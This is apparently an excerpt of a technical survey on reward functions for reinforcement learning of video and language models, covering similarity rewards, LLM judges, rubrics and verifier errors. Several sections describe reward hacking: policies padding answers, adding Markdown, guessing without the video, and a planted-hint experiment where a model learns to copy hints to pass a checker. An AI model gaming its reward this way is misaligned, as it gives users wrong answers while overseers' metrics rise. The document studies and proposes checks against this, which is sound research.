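A similarity reward with plainly worded references would probably reinforce this habit. Adding "probably" to an exact copy of the red-cup reference lowers its ROUGE-1 from 1 to 0.95. In a GRPO group of three plain copies and one hedged copy, the hedged copy gets an advantage of −1.73.

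How well a model can guess answers without the video depends heavily on how the questions are written. *Video-Index* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 only the questions and options from a large collection of video benchmarks. On 4 of 98 benchmarks, the better of the two models beat the reference accuracy for the full task. By contrast, in *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), the small language model Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% on four-option questions, slightly below the 25% expected from chance. Removing the options also makes guessing harder. In *Moment-Video* (2026), which asks about brief events and how often they happen, six models without the video answered only 1.3% to 11.0% of the open-ended questions correctly.

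In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) of the company OnDeck AI compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions about the same videos. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six benchmarks. It scored above chance without any video. With the video, it scored 80.6% on the multiple-choice version of EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person footage. When the researchers withheld the options, two LLM judges accepted only 22.6% and 30.2% of its answers.

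Most of that drop has little to do with how well the model sees. When another model matched the same free-form answers to the closest option, accuracy recovered to 73.9%. The researchers also had a video agent search the footage before showing it the options at the last step. The agent scored 80.8%, almost the same as the 81.0% with the options from the start. On this benchmark, the options seem mainly to have helped the agent express its answer. The wide range also shows how much a free-form score depends on the grader.

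### Right answers with faulty explanations

Testing a model without the video can't show whether its explanation of an answer is true. Nagrani, Menon and colleagues (2025) collected 1,515 difficult video questions, each with five options, for *MINERVA*. For every question, an annotator also wrote out the steps that lead to the answer, in 92 words on average and usually with timestamps. The researchers then examined how models explained their answers.

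Some right answers came with explanations that did not match the video. One question asked in what colours the aliens speak. The model claimed that the video showed only Scrabble and no aliens, and it chose option E because it took that option to mean the question was faulty. Option E in fact listed the correct colours. Another model correctly counted 11 cars passing while a man first speaks, but placed the scene at around 7:15 instead of 0:05. These cases are illustrations chosen by the researchers, so they do not show how common such failures are.

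To grade explanations more systematically, the researchers wrote a rubric with four criteria: whether the model found the right moments, perceived them correctly, reasoned logically and included every necessary step. People and an LLM judge both used it to grade 400 explanations by Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge graded them twice, once with the annotator's explanation as a reference and once without. The table gives the average grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the correlation between the judge's grades and people's grades in brackets.

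| Criterion | People | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.440 | 0.434 (0.79) | 0.711 (0.56) |
| Perception | 0.625 | 0.484 (0.59) | 0.684 (0.45) |
| Logic | 0.770 | 0.848 (0.17) | 0.920 (0.21) |
| Completeness | 0.725 | 0.748 (0.24) | 0.871 (0.07) |

People gave the highest grades for logic and the lowest for timing, so the explanations were stronger in reasoning than in observation. Without a reference, the judge graded timing far too high, which suggests that it accepted confident but wrong timestamps. A reference largely corrected this but didn't help with logic, where the judge's grades hardly correlated with people's. The grades for logic were mostly high, which leaves less variation to correlate.

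The human graders also worked from the reference explanations and did not need to watch the videos. Their perception grades therefore measure agreement with those explanations, much as a similarity reward does, although a person notices when "not" reverses a sentence. Like the reward, the graders could miss a false detail that the explanation doesn't cover. The three models are also much less capable than those of 2026.

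Quan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards*, measured how often a model that makes a correct statement about a video also gets right the simpler facts the statement depends on. They audited video captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, using 200 samples with human-checked labels. Each sample has a main claim about how things in the video relate, a claim about an attribute of one of those things, and a claim that it exists. For example, if a model correctly identifies that a man is holding a red cup, it should also identify that the cup is red and that there is a cup.

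The model got 36.6% of the main claims right. Among those, it got the attribute right in 59.7% of cases, and where both were right, it got the object's existence right in 78.3%. So both the attribute and the object's existence were right for 47% of the correct main claims (59.7% × 78.3%). These percentages are imprecise because only about 73 of the 200 samples had a correct main claim, and the standard error of the attribute figure is nearly 6 points. After training with a reward built from the same kinds of claims, the share of correct main claims with both the attribute and the object's existence right rose to 72%.

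A wrong supporting claim doesn't prove that the model guessed the main one. The model may have perceived the scene correctly and still answered the simpler supporting question wrong. The audit tests whether a model's statements are consistent with the labels and with each other, but not what caused them.

*Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) tested whether models' answers depend on the parts of a video they cite. The researchers trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to support each step of their reasoning with a time and a box around part of the picture. They then blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many correct answers became wrong. For comparison, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

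On CLEVRER, which shows computer-generated objects colliding, hiding the cited boxes overturned 9.7% of correct answers, while hiding the other boxes overturned 4.5%. On NExT-QA, which uses real videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, so the answers hardly depended on the cited boxes. According to an object detector, those boxes generally contained the objects that the models named, so a reader who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

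This is partly because the models had learned to cite two frames, while the object was typically visible in 14 of the 16 they received. When the researchers hid the named object in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% when they hid the comparison boxes, so the answers did depend on the object to some extent. A person who points to one frame as evidence might also give the same answer with that frame hidden, so a small effect from hiding cited evidence is only weak evidence of a perception gap.

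Explanations can also leave out the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), which compares Video-R1 with its own model, reports from a manual inspection that Video-R1 mostly analysed the question and options without referring to what the video shows. Video-R1 received ROUGE rewards for its free-form answers, but the observation can't be attributed to ROUGE, because that reward scored only the final answer and most of its training used other kinds of questions. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) argues that token overlap is unsuitable for detecting this problem, since a grader has to decide whether the facts in the reasoning are relevant and match the footage.

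### A reward for explaining like a person

The closest direct test of a similarity reward on explanations uses still images. In *Guiding Perception-Reasoning Closer to Human in Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Kyoto University asked about 300 people to rate the quality of 1,495 photographs and describe what made each one better or worse. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a caption, reasoning and a quality rating.

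One part of the reward was the ROUGE-1 overlap between the model's caption and reasoning and the human explanation. Another compared the model's rating with people's. For a third part, the researchers gave the model its own caption without the image and rewarded it for rating the photograph correctly. The model also received a small reward for correct formatting. Only 482 of the 7,058 training images had human explanations, so the overlap reward applied to about 7% of them.

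The table shows what the overlap reward and the caption reward each contributed. The first column of results is the average ROUGE-1 overlap with human explanations on 1,013 images. The other two columns are the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, averaged over six data sets.

| Training | Overlap with people | Rating from the image | Rating from the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.443 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
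| With overlap reward | 0.494 | 0.820 | 0.745 |
| With caption reward | 0.457 | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| With both | 0.512 | 0.836 | 0.791 |

(The paper's main results table gives 0.812 for the last figure, but the six results behind it average 0.79.)

The rise in overlap from 0.443 to 0.512, which the paper treats as a step towards human-like reasoning, mainly shows that training worked, because the reward and the measure are the same formula. The formula also measures only recall, so adding words to an explanation can raise its score but never lower it.

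One example in the paper's supplement suggests how much length could matter. Four models describe a photograph of a dog in a vehicle in roughly 35, 50, 190 and 250 words, and score 0.20, 0.26, 0.65 and 0.71 respectively. The longest description, from a variant of the Kyoto model, mentions both a "sharp contrast" and a "general lack of contrast". It also says that the darkness doesn't affect the main details, then that dark tones may obscure some. The paper credits this model with recognising, as people did, that the dark areas reduce the quality. When scored by recall, a description that makes opposing claims can match whichever one the person made.

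Li and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE-1 can reward false statements. In their example, Q-Instruct, an older model trained by imitation, wrongly described a dog as blurred but still earned credit because the human text, which praised the blurred background, contained the word "blur". Q-Instruct was included only for comparison, so the example shows a flaw in the score, not a behaviour that a model learned from the reward.

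In this example, the paper also prints a score of 0.0 for Q-Instruct's text, but its formula gives about 0.42 for the printed texts. "Blur" adds nothing to that score because Q-Instruct wrote "blurry", which counts as a different word. Of the 13 matching words, 11 are function words such as "the" and "is", and the others are "subject" and "background". The false description therefore scores nearly as high as the baseline's average of 0.443, mostly by matching function words.

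The caption test gets closer to perception, because a model can rate a photograph from its own caption only if the caption contains information about the photograph's quality. The overlap reward alone made the wording noticeably more human but barely changed the correlation of these ratings (0.745 against 0.748). Their rank correlation rose slightly, from 0.724 to 0.743. The caption reward clearly improved the ratings but changed overlap little. So in this experiment, more human wording and more informative descriptions were largely separate improvements.

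Even a good result on this test wouldn't show that a caption is true. A model could learn to write "rich colours" for any photograph it rates highly and "soft focus" for the rest, and then recover the rating from those phrases. The researchers told the model to describe only visible content, which discourages outright hints, but any wording that conveys the rating still raises the caption reward.

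### The case for human wording

Explanations that resemble human ones may be useful even if the resemblance doesn't show how a model reached its answer. In the Kyoto comparison, other models tended to treat a blurred background as a defect, while the trained model, like the human annotators, noted that it draws attention to the subject. A photographer can use that remark, and anyone who has the picture can check it at a glance, which isn't possible with a bare rating of 4.1.

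Training on written answers can also teach a model to describe its evidence more accurately. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate answers to 546 questions about household videos. For the 147 questions where the footage gives only a clue, the target answers had the form "Probably X, because C", with C naming the clue. When the prompt allowed guesses, the trained model gave an appropriate guess on 40.4% of such questions, up from 1.6% before training. The researchers had frozen the part of the network that processes images, so the improvement did not come from better vision. A similarity reward that uses references of this kind might have a similar effect, but nobody has tested that.

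Both arguments depend on what the references contain and how readers use the result. In the Kyoto study, closer agreement with human explanations did not reliably improve the model's ratings. On one data set of artificially damaged images, the overlap reward lowered the correlation with people's ratings from 0.702 to 0.670. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning like people and predicting their scores are partly different goals. They did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone judge a photograph.

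Human-sounding wording is most useful to readers who can check it against the material. Checking takes seconds for a single photograph, but people want an explanation of an hour of surveillance footage because they don't intend to watch it all. A false observation is then more likely to mislead them if it is fluent than if it is awkward.

### An experiment to show whether the gap widens

None of these studies shows that similarity rewards widen the perception gap. MINERVA and the caption audit found the faults in models that, as far as the papers report, were not trained on such rewards, so a gap exists without them. The Kyoto study did train a model on a similarity reward, but it measured wording and ratings, not how many of the model's statements were true.

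Researchers could run a preliminary test without training a model. They would sample eight explanations of each clip from one model, ask people who have watched the clip to mark every claim as true or false, and correlate the similarity score with the share of true claims within each group of eight. A negative correlation would mean that GRPO reinforces the less truthful explanations, while a positive one would suggest that the reward makes explanations more truthful, at least at the start of training.

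The full experiment would train copies of one video model on the same questions, with the same reward for the final answer. One copy would get a similarity reward for its explanation, another a random reward, and a third no explanation reward. Explanations would have to stay about the same length, because a model that writes more has more chances to be wrong. Each version would need several training runs. Viewers who don't know which model wrote an explanation would again mark its claims.

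Let $F_0$ be the share of false claims before training, $F_{\text{sim}}$ the share after training with the similarity reward, and $F_{\text{none}}$ the share after training without an explanation reward. The similarity reward has widened the gap if $F_{\text{sim}}$ is higher than $F_0$, $F_{\text{none}}$ and the share after training with random rewards. If $F_{\text{sim}}$ equals $F_{\text{none}}$, the reward has not changed the gap, however much the overlap with human explanations has risen. If $F_{\text{none}} < F_{\text{sim}} < F_0$, training has reduced false claims, but by less than it would have without the similarity reward.

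Viewers would have to check about 1,100 independent claims per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 20% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. The real number would be larger, since claims in the same explanation tend to be right or wrong together.

To detect blind guessing, the researchers would replace each clip with an unrelated one and count how often the model still gives its original answer. Marking claims as true or false doesn't detect it, because a guess can be true. If the model repeats its answers more often after training with the similarity reward than after training without it, the reward has made its answers depend less on the video.

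## Rewards proposed instead

A ROUGE or embedding reward compares an answer with one reference answer. Some replacements compare the same two texts with a more capable network. Others do without the reference, score the answer against a list of criteria, or split the answer into single claims. They all take more computation than counting words, and most have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit.

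### A small scorer trained on ratings

Li and colleagues built PrefBERT, the scorer that did well in their comparison with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, from a modern version of BERT. It has 150 million parameters. Like a reranker, it processes the reference and the answer together, as one string with a separator between them. It condenses the string into a vector **h** and computes the reward

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

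where **w** and *b* are learned and *σ* keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the network on 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer and a rating from 1 to 5. They rescaled each rating *s* to (*s* − 1)/4, so that a 4 became 0.75, and minimised the squared difference between the network's output and this target. Some examples came from MOCHA, whose ratings concern correctness. The rest came from Prometheus-preference, a collection of ratings for longer answers on qualities such as emotional intelligence.

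If a network trained with squared error can't distinguish two kinds of answer, its best output for both is their average rating. Suppose it confuses "puts the red cup on the table" with "takes the red cup off the table", and raters gave half of such answers a 5 and the other half a 1. Its best output is then about 0.5 for all of them, and GRPO will magnify any small differences that remain between its outputs.

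Li and colleagues looked at 26 answers that people had preferred to the starting model's. The PrefBERT-trained model wrote more fluently and kept more reliably to limits such as "explain in 2 sentences". About 81% of its answers used Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, compared with 29% before training and 22% after training on ROUGE-L. Annotators often found the formatted answers easier to read, so the formatting may be a real improvement. But a scorer that gives headings higher scores would do so even when the answer is wrong, and the study doesn't separate this effect from the gain in readability.

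### Reward models without a reference

The reward model in the same study has 3 billion parameters and takes only the question and the answer. Its developers trained it on about 80,000 examples in which one answer was better than another, with a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *x* is the question, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when both get the same score, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, then scoring by length is an easy way to lower this loss.

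The policy trained on this reward wrote answers averaging 710 words. The table gives the 3B models' mean ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training | Words per answer | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed most on the Reddit questions, which ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 gave 92% of the long answers a 4 or 5, while the human raters gave 15% of them a 4 or 5. On the Alpaca instructions, the human raters gave a 4 or 5 to 47.5% of the long answers and 30% of the starting model's, but the long answers still had a lower mean rating (2.75 against 3.2). The gap in mean ratings was more than twice as large on the Reddit questions (2.30 against 3.31). The human raters saw answers to at most 50 prompts from each data set, so these figures are rough, but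 length seems to do more harm on some kinds of question than on others.

Reward models don't always produce this result. Chang's annotators found the policies trained on BLEU and on an 8B reward model about equally good. Perhaps this is because answers in that experiment could be only half as long during training, which left less room for padding.

### Judges that receive the reference

An LLM judge can compare an answer with the reference and return a verdict. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about still images. The judge received only text, to keep visual biases and the limits of vision models out of the grading. It returned 0 or 1 rather than a graded score, to reduce the effect of misjudgements. FrameMind and VideoBrain use judges in much the same way for video.

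Under GRPO, a binary verdict reduces the effect of some judging mistakes but not others. VisionThink samples 16 answers per question. If all 16 are wrong and the judge gives one of them a positive score and the rest 0, that answer's advantage is the same whether its score is 0.3 or 1, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. A binary verdict helps when all 16 answers are about equally good and a graded judge would give them different scores for no meaningful reason.

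With rewards for accuracy and format only, the model improved from 61.6 to 67.5 on MM-Vet and from 68.2 to 71.2 on MathVista, two tests of image understanding. Its score on RealWorldQA stayed at 68.6. The study did not test ROUGE in place of the judge, so it shows that a judge can work as a reward but not how much better it is than word overlap.

Yang and colleagues also ran into a problem with guessing. Their full system first gives the model a reduced image, and the model can request the original. When the researchers took 0.1 off correct answers that had used the original, the model stopped requesting it. It could sometimes guess correctly from the reduced image, and a judge that compares two texts gives a lucky guess full marks. The researchers then made the penalty depend on what share of a question's correct answers came from the reduced image. If the share is below 20%, for example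 one in eight, the model loses 0.1 for answering without the original. Otherwise, it loses 0.1 for requesting the original.

### The probability of the reference answer

Some methods need no separate scorer. The policy writes out its reasoning *z*, the program appends the reference answer $y^*$, and the reward is the probability that the policy itself assigns to that text:

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_t \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

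VeriFree, a 2025 method, uses the product of the reference's token probabilities as its reward. RLPR, also from 2025, uses their mean instead. The difference is large for long references. If a reference has 20 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.12 and the mean is 0.90. If one of those tokens is an unexpected synonym with a probability of 0.01, the product falls to 0.001, while the mean falls only to 0.86.

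This reward avoids part of the paraphrase problem. Every sample in a group has the same reference text, so if the policy is more likely to write "soccer" than "association football", that preference lowers all the rewards and largely cancels out when they are compared. The remaining differences come from the reasoning. But reasoning can raise the probability of the reference if it ends in a confident guess, even when the earlier steps don't support that guess. For video questions, the reward also doesn't test whether the reasoning describes the footage accurately.

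### Rubrics and the effect of ties

A rubric replaces the reference answer with a list of criteria. A judge decides which of them the answer meets, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[\text{criterion } k \text{ met}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, negative for faults. For the red-cup question, a rubric might give 3 points for stating that the man puts the cup down, 2 for stating that it ends up on a table or desk, and −2 for claiming that he drinks from it. A judge that applies it correctly gives the paraphrase ("he sets the crimson mug down on the desk") 1, the fragment "on the table" 0.4, the false answer about taking the cup off the table 0, and "he drinks from it" −0.4. The advantages are +1.45, +0.29, −0.48 and −1.26, which is roughly the order a person would choose.

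In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the judge's instructions affect the policy. They trained models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They varied whether it gave a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, whether it wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and whether it handled the criteria one by one or all in one call. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject. Each change to the instructions therefore has 16 comparisons, from two policies, two judges and four test sets.

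True-or-false verdicts often produce tied rewards. The paper's example is a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, in which 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. GRPO can still learn from this group, because a group contributes nothing only if all eight rewards are equal. The advantages are +0.47 for each of the six tied answers, −0.28 for the answer with a reward of 0.6 and −2.56 for the answer with a reward of 0, so the policy learns to avoid the worst answer but doesn't learn which of the six is best.

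Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings where Zhang and colleagues counted them, and training with ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. The researchers suggest that fewer ties help explain this advantage, but their other experiments make that less certain. The table compares the standard setup with four variations, giving scores from 0 to 1 on both test sets for the subject. The standard setup produces a critique and then a true-or-false verdict for one criterion at a time.

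| Policy, judge, subject | Variation | Tied pairs | Groups with equal rewards | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, small, science | All criteria in one call | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547, 0.516 → 0.494 |
| 1.5B, small, science | All criteria in one call | 32.5% → 57.0% | 4.7% → 25.3% | 0.371 → 0.332, 0.302 → 0.306 |
| 1.7B, larger, medicine | No critique | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 0.261 → 0.262, 0.321 → 0.323 |
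| 1.7B, small, medicine | Critique after verdict | 38.0% → 45.5% | 8.4% → 14.2% | 0.260 → 0.261, 0.313 → 0.324 |

In the third row, nearly two in five groups contributed nothing, yet the policy ended up as good as before. The first two rows mostly show losses, but ties may not have caused the losses, because putting all criteria in one call also made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run each. On this evidence, ties waste computation, but the tie rate alone is not enough to predict the policy's quality.

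### Whether the more accurate judge trains the better policy

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the judges' true-or-false verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models, and their ratings with those models' mean score. For both judges, the format that was more accurate in most settings trained the better policy less often. With the larger judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings but trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the small judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but trained the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

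Part of this may come from how the paper defines accuracy. A rating earns partial credit for being close, while a verdict is either right or wrong, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. GRPO also depends on the order of answers within a group, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose two answers deserve an 8 and a 6 on some criterion, and a judge rates them 6 and 4. Its accuracy is 80%, but the order and the gap are correct. A judge that marks both answers "true" may be 100% accurate, but GRPO can't learn from the two verdicts because they give both answers the same reward.

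Accuracy and usefulness agreed better in the experiments on critiques. Writing the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons and the most accurate judgements in five of eight settings. The researchers suspect that writing a poor critique first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. In some cases, the order of the output mattered more than the size of the judge. With the verdict first, the small judge trained better policies than the larger one in all four science comparisons, although one of those gaps was only 0.001.

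Most of these differences are small. Ratings from the larger judge improved the scores by an average of 0.011, while repeated runs of the same setup often varied by 0.005 to 0.015. No people labelled the judgements or graded the policies. GPT-OSS-120B was the final grader and one of the three models that set the standard for accuracy. It comes from the same family as the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, so it may give unfairly high scores to policies trained on that judge's ratings.

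Zhang and colleagues also used judges without any training. They sampled several answers from an unchanged model and had a judge pick the best one using the rubric, which raised scores by 7.8 points out of 100 with four samples and by 17.2 with 40. Having the model revise its answer once after feedback from the judge raised scores by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Using the judge to pick between half-finished answers was less reliable, and on science questions Llama-3.1-8B scored lower this way than with its ordinary answers at every search size. The judge and the final grader used the same rubric in these tests, so the gains apply only where someone has written a rubric for the question in advance.

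### Checking a caption claim by claim

After their audit of captions whose main claims lacked support, Quan's group trained a model on smaller claims. Quan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Grounded*, describe a reward with three parts. The first uses a parser to convert the sampled caption and the reference into scene graphs, which are lists of objects, attributes and relations. The parser doesn't distinguish repeated objects, such as two different cups, so a further step numbers them. The program pairs each object with at most one object in the other caption and counts an attribute only if it belongs to a paired object. Each type of item then gets a score of

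$$q = \frac{2m}{N_y + N_{y^*}}$$

where *m* is the number of matches and the two *N* are the numbers of items in the captions. This is the F1 formula from ROUGE, applied to facts instead of words. Near-synonyms earn partial credit according to their embedding similarity.

Partial credit raises the scores of paraphrases, but it again gives high scores to captions that mean the opposite. Suppose each near-synonym in "he sets the crimson mug down on the desk" gets 0.8, so the whole paraphrase scores 0.8. "The man takes the red cup off the table" matches every object and the colour exactly. If "takes off" gets 0.5 against "puts on" and the three types count equally, this false caption scores 0.83, which is higher than the paraphrase.

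The other two parts of the reward use the video. A program turns the reference into yes/no questions, some about facts ("Is the cup red?") and some about the order of events. The policy answers them from the video, and its share of correct answers becomes part of the reward. This needs no second model, but the score mainly measures how well the policy can answer questions about the video, and most of the questions don't depend on its caption. The caption adds a question only where it contradicts the reference. If it mentions a blue cup, the program adds the question "Is the cup blue?", and the policy can correctly answer "no". Its score might then rise from three out of four to four out of five. Going by the published formulas, the false colour raises this part of the reward, and the scene-graph part has to offset the increase.

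Invented objects are also hard to detect. The program generates no questions about objects that the reference omits, because they may be in the video. An invented dog therefore lowers the scene-graph score as much as a real dog that the reference omits.

Despite these gaps, the trained 8-billion-parameter model improved on all six video benchmarks, most of all on EventHallusion, a test for invented events (66.8 to 73.4). On the two hallucination tests together, scores fell by 2.2 points when the questions about facts were removed, 1.4 when the scene graphs were removed and 1.1 when the questions about order were removed. Captions improved less, and on a separate captioning test the average grade GPT-4o-mini gave rose from 2.27 to 2.32 out of 5.

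### Adding scores together

If every score has a blind spot, a sum of several might cover more ground. Zeng and colleagues rewarded their medical model with

$$r = \alpha_1 r_{\text{format}} + \alpha_2 r_{\text{ROUGE}} + \alpha_3 r_{\text{reranker}} + \alpha_4 r_{\text{judge}}$$

The judge graded only the reasoning, for its logic (35%), medical knowledge (30%), consideration of other diagnoses (20%) and depth (15%). Its instructions were to ignore the advice the patient would read, so the reward for that advice depended only on format, word overlap and relevance. In the final evaluation, a judge graded the whole response and gave clinical safety a quarter of the marks, but no part of the training reward measured safety directly. Advice that matched the reference except for one dangerous word would lose little reward.

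An average of several scores can also hide large differences between models. On the broader set of medical dialogues, ordinary GRPO and the variant that only reinforces above-average answers both averaged 0.539 over ROUGE-L, the reranker and the judge, but the variant scored 0.134 higher on the judge's grade and 0.095 lower on the reranker's.

The method that gives *EAPO* its name changes the weight GRPO gives good and bad answers. Above-average answers get a weight of 0.2 multiplied by the ratio of the policy's current entropy to its initial entropy. Entropy measures how varied the policy's word choices are, so the weight shrinks as they become less varied. On urology questions, the resulting model averaged 0.664, compared with 0.655 for ordinary GRPO and 0.662 for training only on below-average answers. These averages include only ROUGE-L and reranker scores, both part of the reward.

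### Rising reward, falling correctness

All these rewards accept some wrong answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a small task to show how serious this problem can become. A model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table and writes out the 12-digit result. The program checks only the last two digits and gives a reward of 1 if they are right. Every prompt contains a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earns the full reward. The researchers first trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO on only 320 sampled responses.

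The share of answers that the program accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, but the share that were both accepted and correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This is because the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56% to 98%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs.

The paper derives when *q* grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's weights must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. Under idealised training with tiny steps, *q* grows if

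$$(s_H - s_G) \cdot (s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The term on the left is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The other term is never negative and grows with *q*, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In simulations with simple policies, when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness improved throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the start.

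Moya and colleagues planted the hint and taught the model to copy it, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Their program also accepts every correct answer, whereas a ROUGE reward often penalises a correct paraphrase, which could also reduce correctness.

They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training records alone. The reward depends only on the program's check, so the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients have the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because it uses only the policy and the reward.

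Information from outside the reward helps. The researchers checked whether some accepted answers were actually correct and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely. Checking all accepted answers gave a final correctness of 97.2%, and checking a random quarter, about 72 answers per run, gave 95.2%. The method also removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate, but this mainly sped up learning, and a plain correction ended up about as good. The checks were always right, which human checks of free-form answers wouldn't be.

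### What the rewards cost

| Reward | Input besides the answer | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU or ROUGE | Reference | Counting words |
| PrefBERT | Reference | One pass through 150 million parameters |
| Reward model | Question | One pass through several billion parameters |
| LLM judge | Question and reference | A written verdict from a language model |
| Reference likelihood | Question and reference | One more pass through the policy |
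| Rubric | Question and criteria | One judge call per criterion, or one for all |
| Scene graph and questions | Reference and video | A parser run and several short answers about the video |

BLEU scores answers up to 48 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model, but the policy still has to generate those answers. If scoring takes 10% of the time of a training step, switching to BLEU shortens the step by less than 10%. The choice of reward can affect training time more by changing how long the answers are. Training with Li and colleagues' 3B reward model took 10 hours longer than training with the other rewards, which they attribute to the policy's long responses.

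Rubrics multiply judge calls if the judge scores each criterion separately. With eight answers and ten criteria, each question then needs 80 calls, compared with eight if the judge scores all the criteria together. Someone also has to write the criteria, and the medical training set in Zhang and colleagues' study has about 17,000 questions. In the Thai legal study, the judge reward used about two and a half times as much computing as the embedding reward.

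Quan and colleagues chose their parser over the larger GPT-5.4 mini because it was faster, taking 0.56 seconds per caption against 3.46. GPT-5.4 mini identified attributes better on a sample of 48 sentences (91.3% against 85.8%), but they found the parser good enough.

### Checks during training

Errors that score well under a reward can't be identified from the training records, so a team needs evidence independent of the reward. The most direct evidence is human ratings of the current policy's answers. Ratings collected before training are a poor substitute because the policy's answers change. In Stiennon's summarisation study, ROUGE's agreement with human judgements fell from about 57% to 50% as the model improved.

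In a practical version, the team takes two answers from the same GRPO group, hides their rewards and asks a person to choose the better one. The team then counts how often the chosen answer has the higher reward. With 200 pairs that have a clear winner, the standard error is about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish 60% agreement from chance most of the time. Reading high-reward answers separately also helps, because exploits are concentrated among them. If one in ten of these answers is wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is 26%.

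A second automatic metric costs less and can run at every checkpoint, but it should stay out of the reward and have different weaknesses from it. GPT-4 was a poor check on the 3B reward model because both scored long answers higher, so GPT-4's ratings rose while human ratings fell. BERTScore would be a weak check on a ROUGE reward because both depend on the same reference and can miss a reversed meaning. A judge that receives the video, or a program that tests individual facts, would be more likely to catch errors that ROUGE misses.

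Length and repetition take almost no computation to measure, and a team should record them separately. In Li and colleagues' study, the ROUGE-L model's answers stayed short but became more repetitive, while the reward-model policy's answers grew much longer without becoming more repetitive. Either check alone would have missed one problem. A script can also count stock openers and Markdown, and correlate reward with length within each group of answers. If the longest answer in a group nearly always gets the highest reward, people should compare some long and short answers before training continues.
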